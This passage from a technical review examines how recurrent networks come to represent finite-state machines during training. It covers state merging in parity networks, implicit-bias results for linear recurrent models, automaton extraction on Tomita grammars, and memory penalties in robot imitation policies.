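For the main experiment, van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the squared error, with no penalty on the size of the weights or the memory. They repeatedly extracted a state machine during training, counting two hidden vectors as one state if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. They needed a cutoff because, in the model, the distance between merging vectors decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

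At first the machine had few states and gave random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every history in the training data. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer sequences then dropped suddenly, at all lengths at once. The network was correct on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on.

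A finite machine can explain this jump. Suppose each state can be reached by at least one history of nine symbols or fewer. Every transition then connects two histories in the training data, and the network is right about both. Histories in the same state have the same parity, so we can label each state odd or even. Reading a 1 always changes the label and reading a 0 never does, so the machine is correct for sequences of any length, however many duplicate states it has.

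All 103,460 merged pairs of histories agreed on every possible later output. This matches the condition but is not strong evidence for the mechanism behind it, because any network that fits the training data has to keep odd and even histories apart, whatever made the other pairs merge.

Among pairs that could have merged, mergers appeared only when the shorter history reached a certain length, as the condition predicts. The average distance between hidden vectors rose throughout training, which rules out a general contraction of the vectors below the cutoff. Van Rossem and Saxe also checked the linear approximation and found that, for merging pairs, the linear term stayed at least ten times as large as the next term.

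Some of the redundant states in the extracted machine come from short histories. If no other history leads to the same state as a particular two-symbol history, the network visits that state only at the second step. We should therefore expect some redundant states near the start of the machine, in branches that lead into the states the network visits repeatedly.

Short histories cannot fully explain why some agreeing pairs stayed separate, because some pairs above the threshold length did too. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the vectors in these pairs may never have come close enough to interact. Their model describes how two vectors behave once they are close, but it does not predict which vectors will become close.

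### Why the tree comes first

The model described so far cannot produce the tree. In that model, the distance between a pair with matching targets can shrink but never grow, whereas the networks separated such pairs before merging them.

Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the separation to differences in how fast hidden vectors move during training. A network computes the vector for a history of length 8 by applying the same state update eight times, so a change to the shared parameters affects the vector at each of the eight steps. A hidden vector's effective learning rate should therefore grow in proportion to the length of its history. If two vectors move in the same direction at different speeds, the gap between them widens at first.

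The original model does not capture vectors that separate before merging, because it always measures from the midpoint between them, which makes them move symmetrically. A second version keeps the reference point fixed and needs nine variables instead of three. In its numerical solutions, pairs with matching targets separate and then merge if their learning rates differ. The parity network behaved similarly, and pairs with a larger difference in length were more likely to separate before merging.

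The number of states during training can be misleading. A network that has just fitted its training data may be near its maximum number of states, and a machine extracted at that point would be a tree of memorized histories. After further training, the extracted machine might be much smaller, with little change in the network's training error.

### The effect of data and initial weights

The merger condition implies that more data, which raises $N$, and smaller initial weights, which lower $G$, should both help states merge. Van Rossem and Saxe trained networks over a range of both settings and found a sharp boundary. All the networks fitted their training data, but those on one side of the boundary kept the complete tree and scored 50% on new sequences of length 100, no better than guessing. Those on the other side formed a finite machine and scored 100%.

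Networks with the same architecture and training error can therefore end up with very different numbers of states. The two outcomes have been compared to lazy and rich learning. In lazy learning, a network fits the data with little change to its internal representation, and in rich learning it reorganizes that representation around the task.

*KPFlow* (2025) describes a related effect in 500 recurrent networks whose initial recurrent weights varied in scale from 0 to 3. After training, networks that had started with larger weights had higher-dimensional hidden states, although most networks settled into a similar low-dimensional ring of resting points regardless of their initial scale. These results suggest that traces of a network's starting point can survive training, but they don't show how many histories shared a state, because the experiments measured only dimensionality.

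Parity could have been a special case, so van Rossem and Saxe repeated their experiments on tasks defined by random machines with one to seven states. They also tried parity with a hyperbolic tangent activation function, and with an artificial jump in the output function. The results were qualitatively similar, though noisier with the jump. The random tasks and the hyperbolic tangent network used even smaller initial weights than the main experiment, so these tests extend the result to other tasks and activation functions but not to networks that start with large weights.

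### Linear networks and low dimension

An earlier theorem also shows gradient descent finding a simple solution that the loss does not demand, but it measures simplicity in dimensions. Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, study linear recurrent networks of the form

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + b x_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top h_t.$$

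The inputs $x_t$ are real numbers, $A$ is a symmetric matrix, and $b$ and $c$ are vectors. A small "teacher" network with $\hat d$ hidden dimensions produces the correct outputs. A larger "student" with $d$ dimensions learns from sequences of length $k$.

The sequence $c^\top b,\ c^\top A b,\ c^\top A^2 b, \ldots$ determines everything such a network does, because each entry is the effect of an input on an output a certain number of steps later. Training on sequences of length $k$ depends only on the first $k$ entries. If $d$ is greater than $k$, a student can match all of these and still differ from the teacher by any amount on later entries, so zero training error does not guarantee correct behaviour on longer sequences.

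The theorem says that gradient descent avoids these bad solutions under the following assumptions:

- $d > k > 2\hat d$, so the student has more dimensions than it needs and the training sequences are more than twice as long as the teacher's dimension.
- Both the teacher and the student's starting point are balanced, which means that $b = c$.
- The training data are unlimited, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.
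- The steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, and training reaches zero error.

The student then matches the teacher on sequences of every length, however large $d$ is.

The proof treats the student's responses as moments of a probability distribution, meaning averages of successive powers. Training keeps a balanced student balanced, so in coordinates where $A$ is diagonal with entries $a_i$, each response is $\sum_i b_i^2 a_i^{\,j}$. The weights $b_i^2$ are never negative, so after scaling they form a probability distribution over the values $a_i$. The teacher's distribution has at most $\hat d$ values, and its first $2\hat d$ moments identify it uniquely. If the teacher is one-dimensional, for example, the student must match a mean of $\hat a$ and a mean square of $\hat a^2$. The variance is then zero, so all the weight must lie on $\hat a$.

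In the student's hidden state, a direction with zero weight receives no input, and directions with the same value $a_i$ always move in proportion to one another. The hidden state therefore stays within at most $\hat d$ dimensions, even though the student has more available.

Small initial weights matter here too. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that random initial weights close to zero lead to an approximately balanced network with probability at least 0.75, because the difference between $b$ and $c$ shrinks while their sum grows. In their experiments, 40-dimensional students learned from a five-dimensional teacher, and the error on longer sequences was low when $k$ was above 10 and high when it was below. A similar threshold appeared in linear networks that broke several of the assumptions and in gated recurrent units, a common nonlinear design, although for gated recurrent units the training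 sequence length had to be about four times the teacher's dimension.

A network can have few hidden dimensions and still have many states. For example, a linear network with one hidden number $h$ that sums its inputs will count the ones in a binary sequence. With the output function $(1 - \cos \pi h)/2$, it gives 0 for even counts and 1 for odd ones, so it solves parity at every length. But it never merges two different counts, so a machine extracted from it would have infinitely many states. Conversely, a machine with five states may spread them over five dimensions. The theorem explains how training can remove surplus dimensions, but not whether different histories come to share a vector.

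### Later theory

No later theory settles van Rossem and Saxe's account, but several results narrow the conditions under which gradient descent finds simple memories. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, return to the linear teacher and student with a finite training set. Their networks have a diagonal $A$ whose entries start near zero. For many training sets, the entries grow slowly until one passes a threshold and grows quickly, then perhaps another. Only a few entries become large, which again gives a low-dimensional memory.

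Other training sets disrupt this process, even though all their labels are correct. If a sequence has large values near its end, all the entries of $A$ can start moving together. Slutzky and colleagues prove that adding a single example can cause this. A student trained only on a 1 followed by zeros also comes close to the teacher on longer sequences. If the training set also includes a sequence whose only 1 is in the next-to-last place, the student still reaches zero training error but fails on longer sequences. In an experiment with a less restricted linear network, adding such sequences raised the error from 0.19 to 16.62, on a scale where a network that always outputs zero scores 1.

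The proof covers a narrow setting and certain starting points, which may be a small share of those possible. Still, it complicates the idea that more data favours a simpler memory. In van Rossem and Saxe's condition, more data helps by adding continuations that two histories share. In the harmful example, adding a correct input-output pair makes a low-dimensional solution harder to reach.

Both linear results and van Rossem and Saxe's work use squared error. Networks that choose among discrete options often train on a different loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right option. Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026) analyse linear networks under such a loss in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*. A longer sequence passes through the shared weights more often, so its score can grow faster as the weights grow. The loss then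 depends mostly on short sequences, whose scores grow slowest, and these can determine the final classifier. This result shows that the choice of loss can change how sequence length affects what a network learns, though it does not concern merging.

*A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) supports the finding about dimension. In its approximate solution, the recurrent weight matrix approaches rank one during learning, so it carries only one direction of the hidden state forward, although the state can still take any number of different values along that direction.

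The most direct challenge to Van Rossem and Saxe's mechanism concerns architecture. They present it as one that any sufficiently flexible and smooth recurrent network can exhibit. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) examines linear recurrent networks in which each input selects a transformation of the hidden state, such as a reflection, and a separate pathway adds a term that depends on the input. These networks can represent the exact machine for each task, but with the additive pathway they fitted sequences of length 32 and failed on longer ones. Networks of the same width trained on the same data without the pathway learned the exact machine and were correct up to length 512. One of the tasks was to track every rearrangement of five objects, which takes at least 120 states.

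In a further test, switching off the additive pathway after training, with no retraining, restored exact behaviour in 18 of 20 runs. Those networks had therefore learned the correct machine along with a shortcut that caused errors on long sequences. *The Automaton Underneath* mentions another architecture that has such a term and still generalizes exactly on the five-object task, so the pathway is not always harmful. Van Rossem and Saxe's condition could account for these differences through the constant $C$, which depends on the architecture. But as long as nobody can calculate $C$, the condition cannot predict which architectures will succeed.

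### From parity to policies

Van Rossem and Saxe call their approach relatively simple and say it omits interactions among more than two histories, global effects during training, architectural biases, regularization, and noise. They add that a finite machine may not fully describe a network that handles more complex or continuous data. In a transformer, they found no clear merging of hidden states.

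The model also assumes that the histories seen in training, and the target for each, stay fixed. This is reasonable when a network learns to copy an expert's actions, but doubtful in reinforcement learning, where the policy's own behaviour determines which histories it sees and the preferred action after a given history can change as the policy improves. Two histories may have matching targets early in training and different ones later.

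The model also counts only continuations that occur in identical form after both histories. Parity has many of these because it uses only two symbols. In a video game, the same sequence of screens may never follow both histories, so $N$ could be very small for most pairs. Similar screens might have much the same effect as identical ones if the network responds to them similarly, but the model does not cover that case.

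## Networks trained on tasks whose smallest machine is known

Parity is one of many tasks for which the smallest machine can be worked out in advance. Experiments on other such tasks cover languages, simple control problems and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the successful networks appear to keep more distinctions than the smallest machine needs. The number of extra distinctions is hard to determine because the count depends partly on the method used to compare the network with the machine.

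### Reading a machine out of a network

To count the states of a network with continuous memory, a researcher has to decide which hidden vectors are the same state. Van Rossem and Saxe used a distance cutoff. Koul and colleagues train a quantizer, a component that maps continuous vectors to a finite set of codes, and build it into the network. They call the method quantized bottleneck insertion. It has five steps:

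1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and its observation features, the numbers that its first layers compute from each observation.
2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here every unit of the code must take the value −1, 0 or 1.
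3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy. The memory that passes from one step to the next is now a reconstruction from a code.
4. If the policy performs worse than before, fine-tune it on the recordings until its action probabilities match those of the original network.
5. Run the quantized policy again and tabulate which memory code follows which, for each observation code, and which action the policy takes.

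The table from the last step is the raw machine, with one state for each memory code that occurred.

Rounding to three values causes a difficulty in step 2, because a rounded output does not respond to small changes in the input and so gives gradient descent nothing to work with. Koul and colleagues use the "straight-through" method, which ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. They also replace the usual activation function in the code units with

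$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which has a slope of zero at $x = 0$. The flat stretch makes it easier for a unit to settle on the middle value.

Koul and colleagues then minimize the raw machine, citing Paull and Unger's method for machines with missing entries. They also merge any two observation codes that always lead to the same next states.

The quantizer limits how many states the raw machine can have. Four memory units allow $3^4 = 81$ codes, eight allow 6,561 and sixteen allow about 43 million. In practice a policy visits a small part of the larger code sets.

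### Mode counters

The first test uses artificial environments called mode counters. The environment is always in one of four modes, and each mode has one correct action. The agent cannot see the mode, and it earns its reward at the end of the episode for having chosen the correct action at every step. Koul and colleagues built three versions:

- In Amnesia, the current observation is enough to determine the correct action.
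- In Blind, the observations are useless, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps.
- In Tracker, the observations reveal the mode only at certain times, so the agent has to count steps and also use what it sees.

The policies had eight hidden units each and learned by imitating the optimal policy, which they all matched perfectly. The table gives the number of states before and after minimization for four quantizer sizes.

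| Task | 4 memory units, 4 observation units | 4 and 8 | 8 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 7 → 4 | 7 → 4 | 6 → 4 | 7 → 4 |
| Blind | 12 → 10 | 12 → 10 | 5 → 10 | 13 → 10 |
| Tracker | 58 → 50 | 23 → 10 | 91 → 10 | 85 → 10 |

The smallest machines have four states for Amnesia and ten for each of the other tasks. Amnesia needs no memory, but its machine still needs four states because each state of a Moore machine outputs only one action and the task has four.

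One entry for Blind lists five raw states that minimize to ten, which must be wrong. Minimization cannot add states, and a five-state machine could not have scored 100% on a task that needs ten. The 5 is probably a misprint, since the other three runs had 12 or 13 raw states.

Before minimization, the machines for Amnesia and Blind are only slightly too large, but those for Tracker have up to nine times as many states as they need. The one Tracker run that did not reduce to ten states was also the only one to stay below a perfect score, at 98%. Using either autoencoder alone did not lower that policy's performance, so Koul and colleagues conclude that the errors of the two added up.

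### Seven small languages

The second test uses the Tomita grammars, a long-used benchmark of seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. Koul and colleagues treated "accept" and "reject" as two actions. They trained a network with ten hidden units on each grammar, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and then quantized its memory with eight or sixteen units. They used no observation quantizer because the inputs were already discrete.

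| Grammar | Accepted strings | Smallest machine | 8 memory units | 16 memory units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only ones | 2 | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of zeros after an odd run of ones | 5 | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4 | no three zeros in a row | 4 | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5 | even number of zeros and even number of ones | 4 | 192 → 115 (96% accurate) | 316 → 4 |
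| 6 | ones minus zeros is a multiple of three | 3 | 100 → 12 (98%) | 518 → 11 (99%) |
| 7 | zeros, then ones, then zeros, then ones | 5 | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

Machines without a percentage were 100% accurate on the test strings. All of these reduced to the smallest machine, although some started with dozens of times as many states. Koul and colleagues write that the minimized machines match the known ones for every grammar except the sixth. For grammar 5, this is true only with sixteen memory units; with eight, they report a minimized machine with 115 states, although four are enough.

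The three inaccurate machines stayed too large because minimization preserves behaviour, including mistakes. The minimized machine has to reproduce every wrong answer, which can take extra states, just as one wrong arrow in the four-state parity machine made all four states necessary. For grammar 5, the original network made no errors on the test strings. The quantizer introduced errors, and fine-tuning raised the accuracy only from 95% to 96%. Someone who did not know the correct machine could easily have taken the 115 states as a sign of the network's complexity.

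The raw counts also depend on the quantizer. For grammar 7, the same network yielded 25 states with the small quantizer and 107 with the large one. Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted machines by clustering the outputs of recurrent neurons, and also found that their algorithm could produce different automata. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hidden vectors as exactly as possible, so a larger one may record small differences that a smaller one would round away. Different codes don't show how much two hidden vectors differed, so some of the redundant states in the raw machines may reflect differences too small to matter to the network.

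*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses a different extraction method that starts from observed strings and merges states that the network treats alike. It reports faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars. Among networks with the same accuracy, those trained longer gave more accurate automata from the same amount of data. The paper suggests that this happens because hidden vectors for the same state gradually converge to one vector, even after the network has learned the language perfectly. This agrees with the late mergers that van Rossem and Saxe observed in their parity networks, although easier extraction is only indirect evidence of merging.

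### Regions of hidden space

Researchers looked for machine states inside recurrent networks long before anyone extracted them from game-playing policies. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next symbol in strings from a finite-state grammar, and found that it could learn to recognize the grammar perfectly. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, grouped the hidden vectors by similarity and found that they carried information about the whole path through the grammar, as far as it was relevant to prediction. A network could thus behave exactly like a finite machine while its internal states varied by degrees, and the researchers proposed calling such networks "graded state machines".

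Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a correct network must form separate states if its computation is robust, meaning that it still gives the right outputs when a little noise disturbs the hidden vector. The hidden space of such a network must contain separate regions for the states of a finite machine, and each region must have some volume.

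In a simple version of the argument, noise can move the hidden vector by up to a distance $\varepsilon$ at any step. For the network to be robust, every vector within $\varepsilon$ of one it visits must lead to the same correct outputs, so all of these vectors belong to the same minimal state. The regions around vectors that belong to different minimal states therefore cannot overlap. If the hidden units have a limited range, such as −1 to 1, only finitely many such regions fit, so the network can be robust only on tasks with a finite smallest machine.

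The theorem helps explain why clustering and quantizing hidden vectors can recover correct machines, but it gives no reason to expect the smallest one. A parity network with four well-separated regions, for counts of zero, one, two and three, tolerates noise as well as a network with two. Marzouk describes the idea that hidden states form clusters as a longstanding hypothesis about networks trained on regular languages. This hypothesis doesn't settle whether the recovered machine is the smallest either, because several clusters can belong to one minimal state.

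### Decoding the minimal states

Extraction methods build a machine from the network and compare it with the known one. Another approach starts from the known machine and tests how well its current state can be predicted from the network's hidden vector. *Representing Formal Languages* does this for about 500 random languages, whose smallest machines have up to 14 states. For each language, it trains a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half of them valid, and then trains a decoder to predict the minimal machine's state.

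These decoders' accuracy was "in general not very high", and it fell as the minimal machine grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. The decoders did much better when certain pairs of minimal states were merged, with each successive merger chosen to give the largest gain in accuracy. Fewer states always make decoding easier, but these mergers helped more than random ones.

The merged states often had something in common. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, the first merger combined two states that both read any run of the letters a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the procedure tended to combine states that occur at the same position in the string.

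By the labelling argument, a network that is always correct cannot have fewer states than the smallest machine, yet these networks seem to. If the email network used the same hidden vectors at both places in the address, it would have to misjudge some string. Such errors were possible because the experiment trained each network only to a threshold accuracy. The network may instead have distinguished the two places in a way that the decoder could not learn from the available strings. However, even a very large nonlinear decoder never fitted its own training data perfectly, which is evidence against this second explanation.

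The test cannot detect redundant states. A decoder for parity would correctly label both A and C in the four-state machine as "Even", and would score 100% however many states the network had. High decoding accuracy shows that the network makes the necessary distinctions, which the labelling argument already guarantees for a correct network. To find redundant states, a researcher also has to test whether the smallest machine's state determines the network's state.

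### Testing the map in both directions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues ran this two-way test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using recurrent networks trained on 14 tasks for which the best possible agent is known. In ten tasks, the network predicts the next observation. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which it repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasts 20 steps and has new hidden settings, so the network has to learn about them during the episode.

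In the simplest task, the network watches flips of a coin with an unknown bias and gives the probability that the next flip is heads. If all biases are equally likely in advance, the best prediction after $h$ heads in $t$ flips is

$$\frac{h+1}{t+2}.$$

The best agent therefore has to remember only how many heads and how many tails it has seen. After ten flips, there are 1,024 possible histories but only eleven possible counts. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same memory state, because both contain two heads and one tail.

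Mikulik and colleagues compare the network with the best agent through the idea of simulation. One machine simulates another if some function $\phi$ takes every state of the second machine to a state of the first, in such a way that transitions and outputs still agree. The two directions test different things:

- A function from the network's states to the best agent's states exists for any network that behaves optimally, however redundant it is. It is the labelling from the Myhill-Nerode argument.
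- A function from the best agent's states to the network's states has to choose one hidden vector for each count. It can work exactly only if all histories with the same count lead to the same hidden vector.

Trained networks match the best agent only approximately, so Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to serve as $\phi$ in each direction. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how far the resulting outputs were from the correct ones. Both errors were low in almost all tasks when $\phi$ translated the trained network's states into the best agent's. In the reverse direction, the outputs were often noticeably wrong, even though the trained network's behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the best agent's.

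Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept some information about the order of the observations. This does not surprise them, since nothing in the training explicitly rewards a minimal memory.

The result suggests redundancy but does not establish it, because their method leaves room for another explanation. Before fitting $\phi$, they reduced the network's state from 64 or 512 numbers to two to four principal components, the directions in which the hidden vectors vary most. These components accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance. For the reverse test, they calculated the main components from the best agent's state and set the rest to their averages. If the network's output depends on one of the smaller components, this substitution causes errors even in a network that has exactly one hidden vector for each count.

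Being able to decode the right memory from a network's states is no evidence that training put it there. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks with random weights often translated into the best agent's states about as well as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network gives almost every history its own hidden vector, and a flexible enough decoder can then work out the counts from that vector.

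*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds modules that learn to predict upcoming observations, and repeats the two-way comparison on a bandit task. The networks with these modules had lower state and output errors in both directions than networks trained on reward alone, which suggests that this change in training brings the two machines closer together. If the reverse error measures redundancy, then redundancy depends on what else a network has to learn, and learning to predict can reduce it.

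### Relevant and irrelevant memory

Many agents learn by estimating how much reward each action will bring, and this changes what their memory has to contain. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied such agents in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. One of their environments is a T-shaped maze. The first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down from the crossroads at the end of a corridor. The agent must then walk down the corridor and turn toward the treasure.

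A policy that can see when it has reached the crossroads needs only one bit of memory, for the direction of the treasure. The full state also includes the agent's position. In a corridor of length 50, position and treasure direction have 102 possible combinations before the end of an episode, or about 6.67 bits. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the hidden vector and the belief, the probability distribution over states that an ideal observer would have. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

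This memory is far larger than the policy requires. But Lambrechts and colleagues trained the networks to predict future reward, which loses 2% of its value for every step the agent has to wait. An accurate prediction requires knowing how far away the treasure is, so the position isn't redundant for this task. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that estimating reward generally requires more memory than acting optimally. The networks would have many surplus states compared with the smallest machine for their actions, mostly because of the training target.

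In a second experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added extra variables to the environment that drifted at random and affected nothing. The agent observed them with some noise. During training, the networks' information about these variables fell while their information about the maze rose. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. The same happened in an environment where the agent climbs a mountain, guided only by a noisy reading of its altitude.

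Training thus removed some, but not all, of the memory that the task did not need, even without a penalty on memory. With four extra variables, the networks ended up holding more bits about the irrelevant variables than about the maze, because the random drift contained much more information to begin with. The continued fall in mutual information after the policy became optimal resembles the late mergers in the parity networks, but this measure does not show whether particular histories came to share a hidden vector.

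Like decoding, mutual information with the belief cannot detect redundant memory. Its maximum is the entropy of the belief, which a network that remembered its entire history would also reach. The figure of 6.5 bits shows that the networks stored nearly all the information about their place in the maze. Only the experiment with irrelevant variables tested whether they stored anything more.

### A correct model whose states overlap

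In the newest comparison, a network seems to behave perfectly without having any clear states. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, trained state-space models on tasks from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark collection of control problems such as deciding which of several clients may use a shared resource. Like the linear networks of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues, these models multiply the hidden state by a fixed matrix $A$ at each step and add a term for the input. For each task, Fishell and colleagues generated a correct Moore machine, recorded 10,000 sequences of 20 steps from it, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They counted a sequence as correct only if the model got every output right.

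The models did not reach this standard on most tasks. They reproduced 33.3% of the benchmarks perfectly, compared with 77.3% for L\*, an algorithm that learns a machine by querying its behaviour, and 56.0% for RPNI, which learns one from recorded sequences.

On a task called collector_v2, a model did reach 100% on the test sequences, after 700 passes through the training data. Fishell and colleagues then ran it on 1,000 sequences of five steps and compared its final hidden states with the true states of the machine. In a plot, hidden vectors from different true states overlapped. Three measures confirmed that the match was weak:

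- The adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same items and is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.414.
- The normalized mutual information, which also ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.600.
- The variance between the true states was only 1.89 times the variance within them.

Fishell and colleagues conclude that gradient descent does not recover the structure of the machine in any robust sense. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because they clustered and plotted only the first two principal components of the hidden states. Groups of vectors that overlap in two dimensions can be completely separate in a third. In a parity network, for instance, the two largest components might track how recently the last few 1s arrived, while a small third component is +0.1 after an odd number of 1s and −0.1 after an even number. The plot would show odd and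 even histories mixed together, yet the network could compute parity from the sign of the third component.

In this case the hidden states are almost certainly separated to some degree in the full space. If the model is correct on all 20-step sequences, its hidden states after five steps must differ for any two true states that require different outputs under some continuation of up to 15 steps. The overlap in the plot must then come from the projection, from errors that the test sequences missed, or from true states that are equivalent.

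Redundant states could also produce scores like these. Suppose a parity network had learned the four-state machine, with four perfectly distinct and equally common clusters, each belonging entirely to one of the two true states, odd and even. Compared with the true states, this clustering has an adjusted Rand index of about 0.5 and a normalized mutual information of about 0.67, if the latter is normalized by the average of the two entropies. Both values are close to those for collector_v2. The two indices penalise surplus distinctions as well as missing ones, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which kind of mismatch a model has.

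The architecture may also explain part of the result. If two histories lead to hidden states $x$ and $x'$, then after one more shared input the difference between them is $A(x - x')$, whatever that input is. In a Moore machine, a reset signal can send every state to the start while other inputs keep the states distinct. A linear update cannot do this because its effect on the difference is the same for every input, so the model has to either let old distinctions fade at a fixed rate or keep them.

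Fishell and colleagues prove that a state-space model can represent any Moore machine exactly, but their construction gives the model a combined symbol for the current state and the input at each step. The models in the learning experiment received only the input, so their failures on other benchmarks may reflect what a linear update can represent as much as what gradient descent tends to find. For collector_v2, a decoder trained on the full hidden vector would show whether the true states are really mixed together, and the reverse map that Mikulik and colleagues used would show whether each true state is split into several.

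## Training that penalises or limits memory

The training objectives for most of the networks in the last two sections did not penalise memory. Li and colleagues instead gave their policies a memory with few states and added a penalty on the number of bits it held. They had worked out the minimum memory needed for each task, so they could check whether training reached it.

### A memory with sixteen values

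The policy in these experiments carries only one of 16 codes from each step to the next, so its memory can hold at most 4 bits. At each step, a network computes a new memory vector from the old code, the current observation and the previous action. A quantizer replaces this vector with the nearest of the 16 codes, and the policy chooses its action based on the observation and the new code.

For an episode of $T$ steps, training minimises

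$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big[\ell_t - \beta \log r(C_t \mid O_t)\Big] + L_{\text{quantizer}}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and $L_{\text{quantizer}}$ keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace. The term with $\beta$ is the rate penalty. The function $r$ is a learned estimate of the probability of the code $C_t$ given the observation $O_t$. The average of $-\log r$ is never less than the conditional entropy $H(C_t \mid O_t)$, and it equals that entropy when the estimate is accurate. Training can therefore lower the penalty by using fewer codes for each observation, or by using one code much more often than the others. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each bit adds to the loss, and Li and colleagues usually set it to about 0.001.

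The penalty applies at every step, but a remembered cue reduces the imitation error only when an action depends on it. If $\beta$ is too high, the loss is lowest when the policy forgets the cue. This happened in a small test where the expert chose between two actions with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and an earlier cue determined which action was more likely. Remembering the cue improved the prediction of the expert's action by only about 0.1 bits, at a single step. Four of eight runs learned to remember the cue when there was no penalty, and none did when $\beta$ was 0.01 or higher.

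### Sufficiency before minimality

A policy that always holds the same code has a memory of zero bits, and it fails at every decision that depends on the past. A low bit count therefore means little until we know that the memory is enough for the task, so Li and colleagues test that first. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the class of histories that a correct memory has to determine at step $t$. Their score is

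$$S = 1 - \frac{H(\Gamma_t \mid C_t, O_t)}{H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t)},$$

which is 1 if the code and the observation together determine the class, and 0 if the code adds nothing to the observation. In the main tasks, a run passes if the score is above 0.9 at every waiting step that requires memory, and if a similar score is above 0.9 at the decisions themselves. The exact threshold matters little. In a check of 160 runs, thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 let the same number through.

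Only runs that pass count as evidence about minimality. A fully sufficient memory cannot hold fewer bits than the minimum, so the useful measure is its surplus, the number of bits it holds above that minimum. If the surplus is zero, each required class has exactly one code for a given observation, and the machine has no redundant states in the situations that occurred. Because failed runs are excluded, these figures describe the results of successful training and don't show how often training succeeds.

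The measurement also assumes that past information can affect later actions only through the code. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues let a gated recurrent unit keep its continuous state and quantized only a readout of it. On the two-cue robot task, the readout held 1.06 bits, fewer than the 2 the task needs. The policies still succeeded in at least 97% of attempts because the continuous state carried the rest of the information, which the measurement missed. Quantized bottleneck insertion avoids this error because the code replaces the recurrent state.

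A robot can also store information in the position of its body. Under one policy, the arm drifted to different positions depending on the placement cue, until the two positions were about 2 cm apart. A normal bit count also doesn't rule out information bypassing the memory. When Li and colleagues deliberately leaked the placement cue through the object's apparent height, success rose from 59% to 96% at the largest leak. A check for correct policies with too few bits flagged only one of the 96 runs in this test, because the codes could hold other information that kept their entropy high.

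### What the successful runs remembered

The table compares the minimum with what policies learned under the penalty in three robot tasks.

| Task and stage | Bits needed | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mass (Task A), during the grasp | 0 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Numbered display (readout-2), before the grasp | 2 | 2.00–2.03 |
| Numbered display (readout-2), before the placement | 1 | 1.06–1.23 |
| Two cues, before the grasp | 2 | 2.00 |
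| Two cues, before the placement | 1 | 1.38 |

The researchers ran Task A, the hidden-mass task, with 4 to 512 possible masses. All eight runs passed at every number of masses. With 512 masses, the code held 0.03 bits during the grasp, while an exact record of the mass would take 9 bits.

In readout-2, a display shows a number from a range of 32, 128 or 512 values. The expert chooses one of four grasps based on which quarter of the range the number is in, and one of two slots based on which half. As the range grew, the information in the full history rose from 6 to 10 bits, but the learned memory stayed close to the minimum. Twenty-three of the 24 runs passed.

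In the two-cue task, passing runs kept both cues until the grasp. After the grasp they needed only one bit but held more.

These memories were almost as small in runs without the penalty. With 512 masses and no penalty, the code held 0.10 bits during the grasp, and all eight runs passed. In the two-cue task, removing the penalty only raised the memory before the placement from 1.38 to 1.53 bits. A stronger penalty lowered it to 1.26 bits, but success fell from 97% to 70%.

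The limit of 16 codes doesn't explain the result for masses either, since 16 codes could have stored up to 4 bits about the mass. More likely, storing the mass in memory didn't help the policy copy the expert's actions. When Li and colleagues also trained the memory to identify the mass, and gave it enough codes to do so, it held 8.71 bits about the mass with 512 masses, but the success rate fell to 19%.

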